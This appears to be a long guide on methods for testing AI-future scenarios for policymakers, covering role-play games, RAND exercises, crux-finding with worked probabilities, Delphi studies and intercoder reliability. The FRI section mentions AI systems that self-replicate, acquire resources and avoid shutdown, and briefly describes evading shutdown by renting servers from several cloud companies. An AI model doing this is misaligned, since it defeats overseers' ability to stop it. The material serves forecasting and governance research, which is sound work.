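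The ministry can test this by changing one step at a time and asking whether its training budget would change. If a different president would leave the budget the same, that step is incidental and the original path can stand for both versions. The insurers' refusal needs a branch if it would double the number of training places needed.

Even a scenario that represents only a small set of possible futures can deserve a contingency plan, and Sarma and colleagues note that plans for demanding scenarios often produce tools that help in milder ones. A ministry that works out how to retrain programmers in six months could use the same courses if programming jobs declined more slowly. The scenario's low probability still matters when the ministry decides how much to spend now, before it knows which future will occur.

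The other remedy is to write more paths, but good ones are scarce. The AI Futures Project held a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered poor. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly escaped and took over. Others skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions open. The period-by-period form makes such gaps easy to see because an author has to write something under every date. But the judges judged mainly on plausibility and had their own scenario, so they may have been harder on entries that differed from it.

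Some scenarios take half a year to write, but at some workshops authors write one in three hours and spend the next hour reading one another's. If the scenarios date their events, two authors can find the month in which their stories diverge. For example, they may agree on everything until an insurer's decision in 2028, in which case the ministry knows where to look for evidence. An author can also save time by accepting most of *AI 2027* and rewriting it from the first event that seems wrong.

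### Giving each actor to a different player

A lone author has to decide what every actor in the story does, including both the Chinese government and the American company, and knows all their plans. In a role-played game, different people play each actor, and they want different things and can't see one another's plans. A facilitator describes the situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator announces the results.

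Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games about AI. It grew out of unstructured role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

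Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing export controls or hacking a rival, and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep either choice secret. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. The results depend on each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, the facilitator's judgement, and often dice rolls.

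The teams advance through two lines of technology by doing research, one for language and understanding the world and one for learning to act in complex environments. Each advance can bring problems such as disinformation or unemployment, which players may or may not deal with. The last level is "radically transformative AI", whose effects the designers compare to those of farming or the steam engine. A team that reaches it can deploy it, and a dice roll then determines whether it is safe.

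The same things happened in game after game. Companies raced each other and often neglected safety in their own research while telling governments how important it was. Most teams pretended to play fair but cheated in secret. States often stole AI secrets, and some players discovered only near the end that a rival had what they had spent years developing. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Governments tended to respond to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. The global stability score started at 7 out of 10 and could drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

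The games were most dangerous when one side was about to win. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked to stop the leader, usually by hacking but sometimes with troops and in a few games with nuclear weapons. The few agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly often broke down because someone secretly defected. The games that went well almost always involved cooperation between rivals, and many included a pause before the most advanced systems existed. But teams that had radically transformative AI never delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game.

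### What the rules, players and facilitators contribute

The 43 games are observations of how certain people behave under certain rules, not of how an AI race unfolds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and link each recurring outcome to the part of the game it depends on, so readers can see how much the rules contribute.

| Recurring outcome | Rule or design choice that favours it |
|---|---|
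| Widespread hacking and theft of secrets | Teams have a score for cyber power and can act in secret |
| Governments respond too late | Teams get two policy actions a turn, and companies' progress keeps creating problems unless governments act early |
| Treaties break down | In some games, the facilitator asks each signatory in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| US strategy changes abruptly | A US election takes place every second turn, and dice help decide it |
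| AI advances very fast | The designers set a faster pace than they themselves expected |
| Survival depends on luck | A dice roll determines whether the final system is safe |

A realistic rule can still produce a useful result. American elections do take place every four years, and governments do have limited attention. The designers chose the fast pace to shake players' assumptions, then found that it was closer to real progress than their own estimates had been. But the games aren't evidence that governments will be too slow, because the designers built them so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early.

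In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into the regulation of frontier AI. The study leaves out the games that used it, which keeps the 43 games more alike, but comparing the two sets could have helped show why governments lagged behind. Players in government roles had often struggled to think of effective regulation. If governments still lagged behind when players had the tree, a lack of ideas was probably not the main cause. If they caught up, the earlier result was due more to the players' limits than to how governments behave.

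Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so they were far from representative of the world's leaders. Nearly half the games took place in the UK. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Their knowledge made the moves more realistic, but they also brought shared assumptions. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators suspect may reflect the players' own concerns. Technical players focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused on regulation and markets.

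The portrayal of China is particularly uncertain. Players acting as its government tended to be steady and careful about safety, and the facilitators became more open to the idea that China might win the race. But the players were mostly Westerners, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so their choices are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

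Facilitators have great influence because players can propose almost anything. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, whereas a Chinese takeover usually goes through. Complete nationalisation was then more common in China. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form asked them to rate eleven themes, including espionage and military threats, which may have made those themes easier to remember. A colleague who had run none of the games led the review, and each facilitator listed conclusions separately before they compared them. These steps reduced the facilitators' influence on one another during the review, but they had already been exchanging lessons for years.

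The most informative results are those that went against what the players or designers wanted. Players who cared about AI safety still eventually deployed risky systems, but doing so could also win them the game. A variant in which teams score equally well for never building such a system would show whether the competition or the scoring was responsible.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises have a narrower purpose. The players usually all advise one government, and they respond to a crisis that has already begun. Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. They total more than 1,400 player hours, or around 13 players per session. The stated goal is to prepare for such crises rather than predict them.

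In the American version, participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group must agree on what to recommend. One scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency", begins with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Across its four sessions, players kept returning to the need to find out who or what was behind the attack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in another scenario, about AI that helps people make biological weapons, asked for better disease surveillance, early warning and counterintelligence.

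The European series consists of 17 games, held in Europe or based on European scenarios, that ran between October 2025 and February 2026. According to RAND, each game presents a plausible future in which advances in AGI have outpaced governance, and players must work out an immediate response and a longer-term one. The results are the players' views on which issues Europe would face, which capabilities it would need, and which "playbooks", or planned sequences of action, it should have ready. An official can use these results as a checklist and, if players in several games ask for something that no European government has, look into what it would cost.

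The recurring results of these games are therefore needs that players perceive, and some of them come from the games' design. Every game starts with governance already behind, so players can't discover whether it will fall behind, and they are very likely to conclude that Europe should have prepared earlier. Players with two hours to handle a crisis will also tend to ask for new capabilities, since they have no budget to balance and nobody plays the finance ministry. Organisers could learn more by giving players a fixed sum and making them choose how to spend it.

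Players' advice can also depend on how they define AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that in a scenario called Two Moonshots, players' definitions affected how much time they thought the government had, and therefore what they advised. Players who thought the first to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Defining AGI at the start will make answers more comparable, but may also push the group towards one of them. It is safer to ask players to write down their own definitions before the game begins.

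The seniority of players can also vary. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate programme of exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Such officials know which powers a minister has and how long a decision takes, which an AI researcher would probably have to guess. But they may be reluctant to suggest that their own department would fail.

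A game modelled on Intelligence Rising would better show the labour ministry how insurers, software firms and colleges might react to one another, while a RAND-style session would test what the minister could do in the week after junior hiring collapsed. The organisers should run the game at least twice from the same starting point, changing the facilitator and having the people who play insurers and firms swap roles. If hiring collapses both times, they can change the rule that lets insurers cover unchecked code, then play again. If it collapses only when AI researchers play the insurers, the ministry should talk to some insurers before it changes its budget.

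## Cross-examining the scenarios

Someone who writes a scenario usually knows it too well to see what is missing. A first-time reader of the ministry's fast scenario may immediately ask why firms would stop hiring juniors when they will need senior programmers ten years later. Its author, after a month of thinking about insurers, may never have considered the question. **Cross-examination** is structured questioning of a scenario's assumptions and causal steps by people who did not write it. Without that structure, people tend to discuss the most striking event, such as the hospital's software failure, and may never get to the steps that affect the ministry's budget.

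### A procedure for one scenario

An author, two or three critics and a moderator can work through one scenario in about half a day:

1. The author numbers the causal steps, states the assumptions behind each, and estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The critics write down their own estimates before anyone speaks.
2. Each critic restates the scenario, and the author corrects the restatement until it is accurate. Nobody objects to anything yet.
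3. The critics question every step in order, including the ones that seem obvious.
4. The author and the critics each name something that would change their minds, with a date, a person or body to judge whether it has happened, and the estimate they would then give.
5. The author revises the scenario. For each objection, the author either changes the text or writes down why not, and any objection that a critic still holds stays in the document beside the step it concerns.

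The restatement prevents arguments about things the author never claimed. A critic might restate the claim as "firms stop hiring juniors once insurers cover unchecked code", and the author might answer that only large firms stop, because small ones can't afford the insurance. Without the restatement, the critic could spend an hour showing that small firms will keep hiring, which the author already believes.

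It helps to know what kind of claim is in dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The ministry's critics could ask all four kinds of question about the step from AI finishing month-long projects to firms no longer hiring juniors. Has an AI system "finished" a project if a person had to restart it twice? How many juniors now do work of that kind? Why wouldn't firms use the savings to take on more projects and hire more juniors? Does the ministry owe a displaced programmer a comparable job, or just a job? The group can agree on a definition in a few minutes and look up the number of juniors. The causal question needs evidence that may not exist yet, and the moral question can't be answered with evidence.

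Sometimes a participant, such as an employee of an AI company, insists that a step is sound but can't disclose the reason. The record should then list the step as unsupported.

The author, not the group, should decide what to change. If critics could vote on the text, they would probably remove whatever most of them found unlikely, and the fast scenario would drift towards the moderate one. The organisers should also keep the earlier version so that readers can see which objections led to changes.

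### Finding the step that divides people

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Charlie Griffin ran a workshop that used forecasts to guide this kind of questioning. Participants first wrote scenarios in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed, discussed and revised one another's scenarios in groups of three. Readers assumed that a scenario had come true up to a certain stage and estimated when superintelligence would then arrive. On the same assumption, they also estimated how likely humanity was to lose control of its future, and how likely things were to turn out well. The workshop ended with free discussion and more revision.

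These conditional forecasts can show where two people disagree. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that junior hiring will collapse by 2030. The critic would raise this to 15 per cent if AI systems finished month-long projects, to 35 per cent if insurers also covered unchecked AI code, and to 80 per cent if several large firms then began to use such code. The largest increase comes at the last step, so the group should spend most of its time on whether firms would use unchecked code.

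Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time, but they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers concluded that a workshop with much more writing and less discussion might be better. Lifland thought the original workshop's main value was in getting people to do something they already wanted to do, and he suspected that a similar format could work substantially better.

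Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a colleague later ran a modified version for a student group. Participants spent two hours reading and discussing, then four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups. The organizers no longer had participants make forecasts about one another's scenarios, and thought this was an improvement. They also had participants predict scores on seven AI benchmarks, and decided afterwards that three would have been enough.

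This counts against recommending conditional forecasts, but the evidence is weak. A satisfaction survey doesn't measure whether the discussion improved the scenarios, and nobody compared the two formats on the same group. The forecasts may simply have taken too long. Each participant could have had to make up to 30 forecasts, answering three questions at each of five stages in two other people's scenarios. The ministry needs only one question, about junior hiring, and could ask it at the two or three stages that affect its budget.

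### How much a crux can settle

A **crux** is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Suppose A, who wrote the ministry's fast scenario, thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that junior hiring will collapse by 2030, while B puts the chance at 10 per cent. They agree to watch whether a major insurer starts to cover unchecked AI code by the end of 2027. A gives this a 60 per cent chance, and B gives it 20 per cent.

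| | A's estimate of a collapse | B's estimate of a collapse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| If an insurer covers unchecked code | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| If no insurer does | 47.5% | 5% | 42.5 points |

To be consistent, A's present estimate must equal the average of A's two later estimates, weighted by how likely A thinks each outcome is: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 70. The same calculation for B gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The moderator can therefore ask each person for only three numbers and calculate the fourth. If *p* is the present estimate, *c* the chance of the indicator and *q* the estimate if it appears, then the estimate if it doesn't appear is (*p* − *cq*) / (1 − *c*). If the result is below zero or looks absurd to the person, they should reconsider one of the other three numbers.

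A expects the gap to shrink from 60 points to 50, since 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 42.5 = 50. B expects it to shrink to 45, since 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 42.5 = 45. This is a good crux because the gap narrows whatever the insurers do. However, at least 42.5 points will remain.

The calculation also shows that only 10 to 15 of the 60 points between A and B come from different expectations about insurers. If B adopted A's view of the insurers and changed nothing else, B's estimate would rise to 20 per cent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5), leaving a gap of 50 points. If A adopted B's view of them, A's estimate would fall to 55 per cent, leaving a gap of 45. The rest of the gap comes from different beliefs about what firms will do once the insurers have decided, so the critics should look for their next crux there.

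Some questions look like cruxes but can't be expected to narrow the gap. Suppose A's estimate is 70 per cent and B's is 10, and both give a new law on liability for faulty AI code a 50 per cent chance of passing. A thinks the law would reassure firms, and would move to 80 per cent if it passed and 60 if it failed. B thinks it would frighten them, and would move to 5 if it passed and 15 if it failed. The gap would be 75 points with the law and 45 without it, which averages to the original 60. The same holds for any question where both sides give the same probability of a yes, as long as A's estimate stays above B's either way. A moderator looking for a crux can therefore start with events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

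### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach on a much harder dispute, after domain experts and forecasters ended its tournament in wide disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023. It brought together eleven "concerned" participants, most of them recommended by people at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

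The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and had participants spend about an hour each on four.

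| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Individual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Six lowered their estimates, none raised them |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error |

Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and when the researchers asked everyone for their reasons, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same two months reading the news without debating, so it can't show how much the debate itself contributed.

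The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The concerned group gave this a 25 per cent chance and the sceptics 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. The insurance question in the worked example would narrow the gap by between 17 and 25 per cent.

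The wording of this crux could still cause disagreement in 2030. As one reader pointed out, avoiding shutdown could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that another copy starts when one goes down, or breaking into a secure private data centre, which is much harder. Participants similarly complained that another question didn't say who would decide whether an AI system had demonstrated the behaviour.

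Some popular topics mattered very little. The typical member of either group would not change their estimate of the risk on learning whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year up to 2030, or whether the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Some dramatic events were also poor cruxes. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1.3 per cent if AI systems caused two incidents with large and rising numbers of deaths, but the sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting for it. The study calls such events "red flags". The ministry should keep its own list of them, because an unlikely event that would overturn its plans is worth watching for even if it does not help settle an argument.

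The most informative question for each group was whether its peers would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five well-known researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and the sceptics' was about other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would suggest that important new information had emerged, though deference could also explain it. This gives the ministry a reason to include at least one critic who broadly agrees with the author, since the author is more likely to take their objections seriously.

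Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written. But the researchers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether they felt understood. Some participants said the other side had misread them. Having people approve each restatement of their own arguments is a stricter test.

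Part of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. A and B could check whether timing explains part of their own disagreement by estimating the chance that junior hiring collapses by 2040 as well as by 2030. If B's estimate rose from 10 per cent for 2030 to 60 per cent for 2040, their disagreement would be mostly about timing.

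Cross-examination may still be useful. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. The cruxes had to resolve by 2030, while the main question extends to 2100, and someone who starts at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect to move far. The ministry's question resolves in 2030 and its indicators can appear within a year or two, so its cruxes should settle more. But some opposing views can each fit almost any evidence, and 80 hours of effort is far more than most panels can give.

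Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations report similarly mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A result like that could help the ministry even if A and B still disagree at the end. If both now expect large firms to stop hiring before small ones do, the ministry knows to watch the large firms first.

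### Anonymous rounds compared with open debate

In a Delphi study, the discussion is written and anonymous, so nobody knows whether an argument came from a professor or a student. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries to compare the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The experts first rated the risks in September 2025. In October they saw the distribution of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

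The study consulted more people than a workshop could. It also set a strict standard for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to match it exactly. Among ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met this standard, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

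The experts' largest remaining disagreement was over how likely the worst outcomes were. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they gave catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) an average probability of 21.5 per cent, but individual estimates differed sharply. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but doesn't resolve them, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that this may not resolve them either, though it could show the reasons for them.

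Written rounds also make misunderstandings slow to correct. One question asked how severe harm to AI systems themselves might be, but the scale described only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment. The experts' comments showed that they had interpreted the question differently, and the researchers left the answers out of their main charts. Another part asked for estimates if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept this description short to avoid steering the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, whereas in a live discussion someone would probably have asked which policies were meant.

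The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. An answer that stayed the same for three rounds therefore may or may not reflect careful thought. Because experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, those who knew little about a risk, and may worry less about it, never questioned its ratings. When all the experts could pick their top three concerns from the full list, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity.

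The ministry can combine the two methods. An anonymous written round before the workshop would show which steps of the fast scenario people dispute most. The critics could then question those steps in person, where misunderstandings are easy to correct, and everyone could submit a final anonymous estimate in writing. This adds one form before the workshop and one after.

### Real and assigned dissenters

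If nobody on the panel disagrees with a scenario, the organisers can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against it whatever they believe.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in laboratory experiments published in 2001. Groups that heard a minority view from someone who really held it produced more and better solutions to a problem than groups that heard the same view from a person playing a role. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held, possibly because they felt that hearing the other side was enough and that they didn't have to persuade someone who was only pretending to disagree.

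In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published a similar result for groups of employees and managers making a business decision. Such groups tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer, and real disagreement within the group did more to prevent this than an appointed advocate. But an advocate may still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than those who relied only on an expert's recommendation.

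None of these experiments involved scenarios about AI, and an hour-long laboratory task may not be a good guide to a panel that meets for months. But the experiments do support the earlier advice to recruit at least two people who hold each important minority view. If the ministry can't find a panelist who doubts that firms will trust unchecked code, it could invite an insurer or a software buyer with that doubt to a single session, and use a devil's advocate only if that fails. The record should show which objections came from an appointed advocate, because readers may otherwise assume that a panelist held those views.

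### Rank, eloquence and the pressure to agree

Suppose eight officials and experts fill in a form before the session, estimating the chance that junior hiring will collapse. Four write 60 per cent and four write 10. During the session, the ministry's deputy head remarks that 50 sounds about right, and in a show of hands seven people say "around 50". On the anonymous form at the end, four people write 60 and four write 10. Nobody has changed their mind, but without the two sets of forms the minutes would show near-agreement on 50.

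The signs differ depending on what went wrong:

| Distortion | Signs in the record |
|---|---|
| Rank | Public estimates move towards the number given by the most senior person, and few people give a reason of their own |
| Eloquence | Estimates jump after a good speaker has finished, but nobody can name the step that persuaded them |
| Pressure to agree | Public estimates bunch together while anonymous ones stay apart, or critics withdraw objections although the author has neither answered them nor changed the text |

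Each sign has innocent explanations. A senior official may know something that the others don't, and a good speaker may also be right. People sometimes withdraw an objection because they have found the answer themselves. The organisers can usually tell the difference if everyone who changes an estimate writes down which step or piece of evidence led to the change. Others can check a reason such as "the insurers' losses in 2025 were smaller than I thought", but not "a convincing presentation".

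Anonymous rounds reduce the influence of rank but don't remove the pressure to agree. Someone who sees that most people answered 60 per cent may move from 10 to 40 to avoid standing out. If many people move towards the median without giving a reason, the second round has probably added conformity rather than knowledge. The ministry's form should therefore require a reason for every change, and for keeping an estimate that is far from the median.

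Having a critic restate the scenario as a plain list of steps also reduces the influence of vivid details, because the list leaves out the characters and dialogue. To reduce it further, the moderator can have someone other than the author present the scenario, which also helps authors who write better than they speak.

The opposite problem is a discussion so hostile that people defend their positions instead of thinking about them. Moderators in the adversarial collaboration stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. In the record, hostility would probably show up as objections about a person's motives or competence, and as an author who rejects every criticism with much the same answer. The ministry's moderator can then call a break and ask both sides to go back to restating each other's views.

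To show any of this, the organisers must be able to follow one person's estimates through the session without revealing who that person is. The Forecasting Research Institute gave every participant an alias, with initials from A to K for sceptics and from P to Z for the concerned group, and published individual forecasts and reasons under those names. Readers can see that Xander lowered an estimate or that Gus distrusted long-range forecasts. On a panel of eight, colleagues might recognise someone's way of arguing even under an alias, so the ministry should ask its participants before publishing anything in their own words.

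## Drawing out common themes and lasting disagreements

After cross-examination, the labour ministry has revised scenarios, written objections, anonymous estimates and perhaps 200 pages of transcript, but the minister will read only two pages. An official who writes those two pages from memory will probably favour the most vivid remarks, or the ones closest to their own view. The organisers therefore need a method that lets someone else trace every finding back to what participants said.

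### From transcript to finding

Social scientists use **thematic coding** for this. A note-taker writes down each claim separately, with the speaker's alias and the scenario it concerns. A coder labels the claims with codes, short descriptions such as "insurers hold firms back", then groups related codes into themes. The best-known version, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published in 2006, has six phases: reading the material closely, coding it, looking for themes, checking them against the material, defining them and writing them up. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI affects junior software developers, uses this version partly because the coder doesn't need a theory before starting. The ministry already has a list of disputes, so it can begin with a code for each side of each dispute and add codes for anything unexpected, such as the size of a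 firm.

A list of separate claims doesn't show who was answering whom. If three people mention insurers, they may have had the same idea independently, or one may have made the point and the other two agreed out of politeness. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes a six-week search for uses of AI in a company, in which the researchers took notes on a template that recorded where participants disagreed or added to one another's accounts. The ministry's note-taker could use a similar template.

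Grouping also loses detail. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI might help scientists with physical work, counted help with pipetting as a "hands-on physical chore". That category is sensible for a study of general types of help, but too broad to be useful to someone who builds pipetting robots. Similarly, "large firms will stop hiring juniors" and "small firms can't afford the insurance" would both fit under "changes in hiring", but the ministry needs to know the difference, so its report should list the codes under each theme.

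Before a theme goes into the report, the coder searches the transcript for claims that contradict it. Suppose the theme is that firms will stop hiring juniors once AI systems finish month-long projects, and the coder finds a bank's software buyer who said that regulators require a named person to check every change. The theme then has to exclude regulated industries, or the report has to mention the exception. The report should also include how many people supported the theme, disputed it or never mentioned it, because people who didn't mention it may not agree with it.

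Finally, the participants correct the draft. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a chance to review their quotations. But someone can approve a quotation and still object to the theme it illustrates, so the ministry should send out the themes as well. Some people will want to soften what they said, and the organisers can accept a correction but keep the original wording on file to tell a misunderstanding from a change of mind.

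The same study shows how much a count can depend on the coding. Its abstract reports that 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In the main text, 10 of the 20 who clearly addressed a similar question expected developers to keep such systems internal, and six gave more nuanced answers. The first figure probably uses a looser definition than the second, so readers need the definition behind each count, whether a person or an AI system did the coding. In this study, the first author coded the interviews, and Anthropic's Claude sorted people's positions for the charts, reading one anonymised transcript at a time with the option of answering "unsure".

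### Do two coders read the same thing?

Two people can test whether a code is clear by applying it independently to the same statements. Suppose coders A and B read 50 statements and mark those that contain the theme "firms won't trust unchecked code". A marks 20, B marks 24, and they agree on 42 of the 50.

| | B marks the theme | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks the theme** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
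| **A doesn't** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | 24 | 26 | 50 |

A's 20 marks and B's 24 add up to 44. This total counts each shared mark twice and each of the eight disagreements once, so there are (44 − 8) / 2 = 18 shared marks.

Agreement on 84 per cent of the statements sounds good, but two people who marked statements at random would also agree fairly often. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

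κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *Pₒ* is the observed agreement, 0.84, and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to calculate *Pₑ* from each coder's own totals. A marks 40 per cent of the statements and B marks 48 per cent, so by chance both would mark 0.40 × 0.48 = 19.2 per cent and both would leave 0.60 × 0.52 = 31.2 per cent unmarked. *Pₑ* is therefore 0.504, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.336 / 0.496, or about 0.68. *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out that the top of the fraction is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the bottom is the most that could have been achieved. A and B therefore achieved about 68 per cent of the possible improvement on chance.

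Researchers have not agreed on whether 0.68 is good enough. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels it "substantial", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary. UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls the same value "moderate". The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 statements, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.88.

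Kappa can be low when a theme is rare, even if the coders agree on most statements. If each coder marks three of the 50 statements and they share only one, they agree on 46 statements, or 92 per cent. But chance alone would produce 88.7 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.29. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes recent criticism of the way Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement, and the growing popularity of Gwet's alternative. The ministry can avoid this dispute by publishing the four counts along with the kappa.

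The eight disagreements are more useful than the score. B marked six statements that A did not. If most of these are about insurers, the coders have probably never settled whether an insurer's distrust counts as a firm's. They can write a rule and test it on 50 new statements, since they have already discussed the old ones. They should calculate kappa before they talk, because a junior coder may defer to a senior one, or the two may trade concessions.

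*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) reports that some qualitative researchers consider intercoder reliability checks inappropriate or unnecessary, but argues that they have many benefits. A high kappa shows only that two people read the statements alike, and two officials from the same ministry may share a misreading. But the check takes a few hours, and it catches vague codes before anyone bases confident findings on them.

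### The CSET workshop on AI research automation

In July 2025, CSET brought together leading AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half of private discussion. They discussed how AI contributes to AI research, what different trajectories would mean, which indicators would distinguish them and what policymakers might do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results.

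Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, four of which Toner and colleagues describe.

In the **explosion** model, AI takes over a growing share of AI research. The productivity gain might start at 20 per cent and rise to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, because faster research soon removes the remaining obstacles. The **fizzle** model starts the same way, but the extra research doesn't yield enough progress to sustain the acceleration. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the latest took 12 months to develop. If every generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take nine months and just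 under seven. If every generation needs three times as much, they take 18 and 27 months.

The **Amdahl's law** model is named after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process has diminishing returns, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. For example, if a research project needs 100 weeks of work and AI can do 90 of them ten times as fast, those 90 weeks shrink to nine and the other ten remain. The project then takes 19 weeks, which is 5.3 times as fast. In general, if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

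| Share of the work AI takes over | AI works 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even an infinitely fast AI system can't speed up research more than tenfold if people still do a tenth of the original work. One question in CFG's scenarios is whether AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. If AI works ten times as fast as people, it would have to take over about 74 per cent of the work to reach a threefold speedup.

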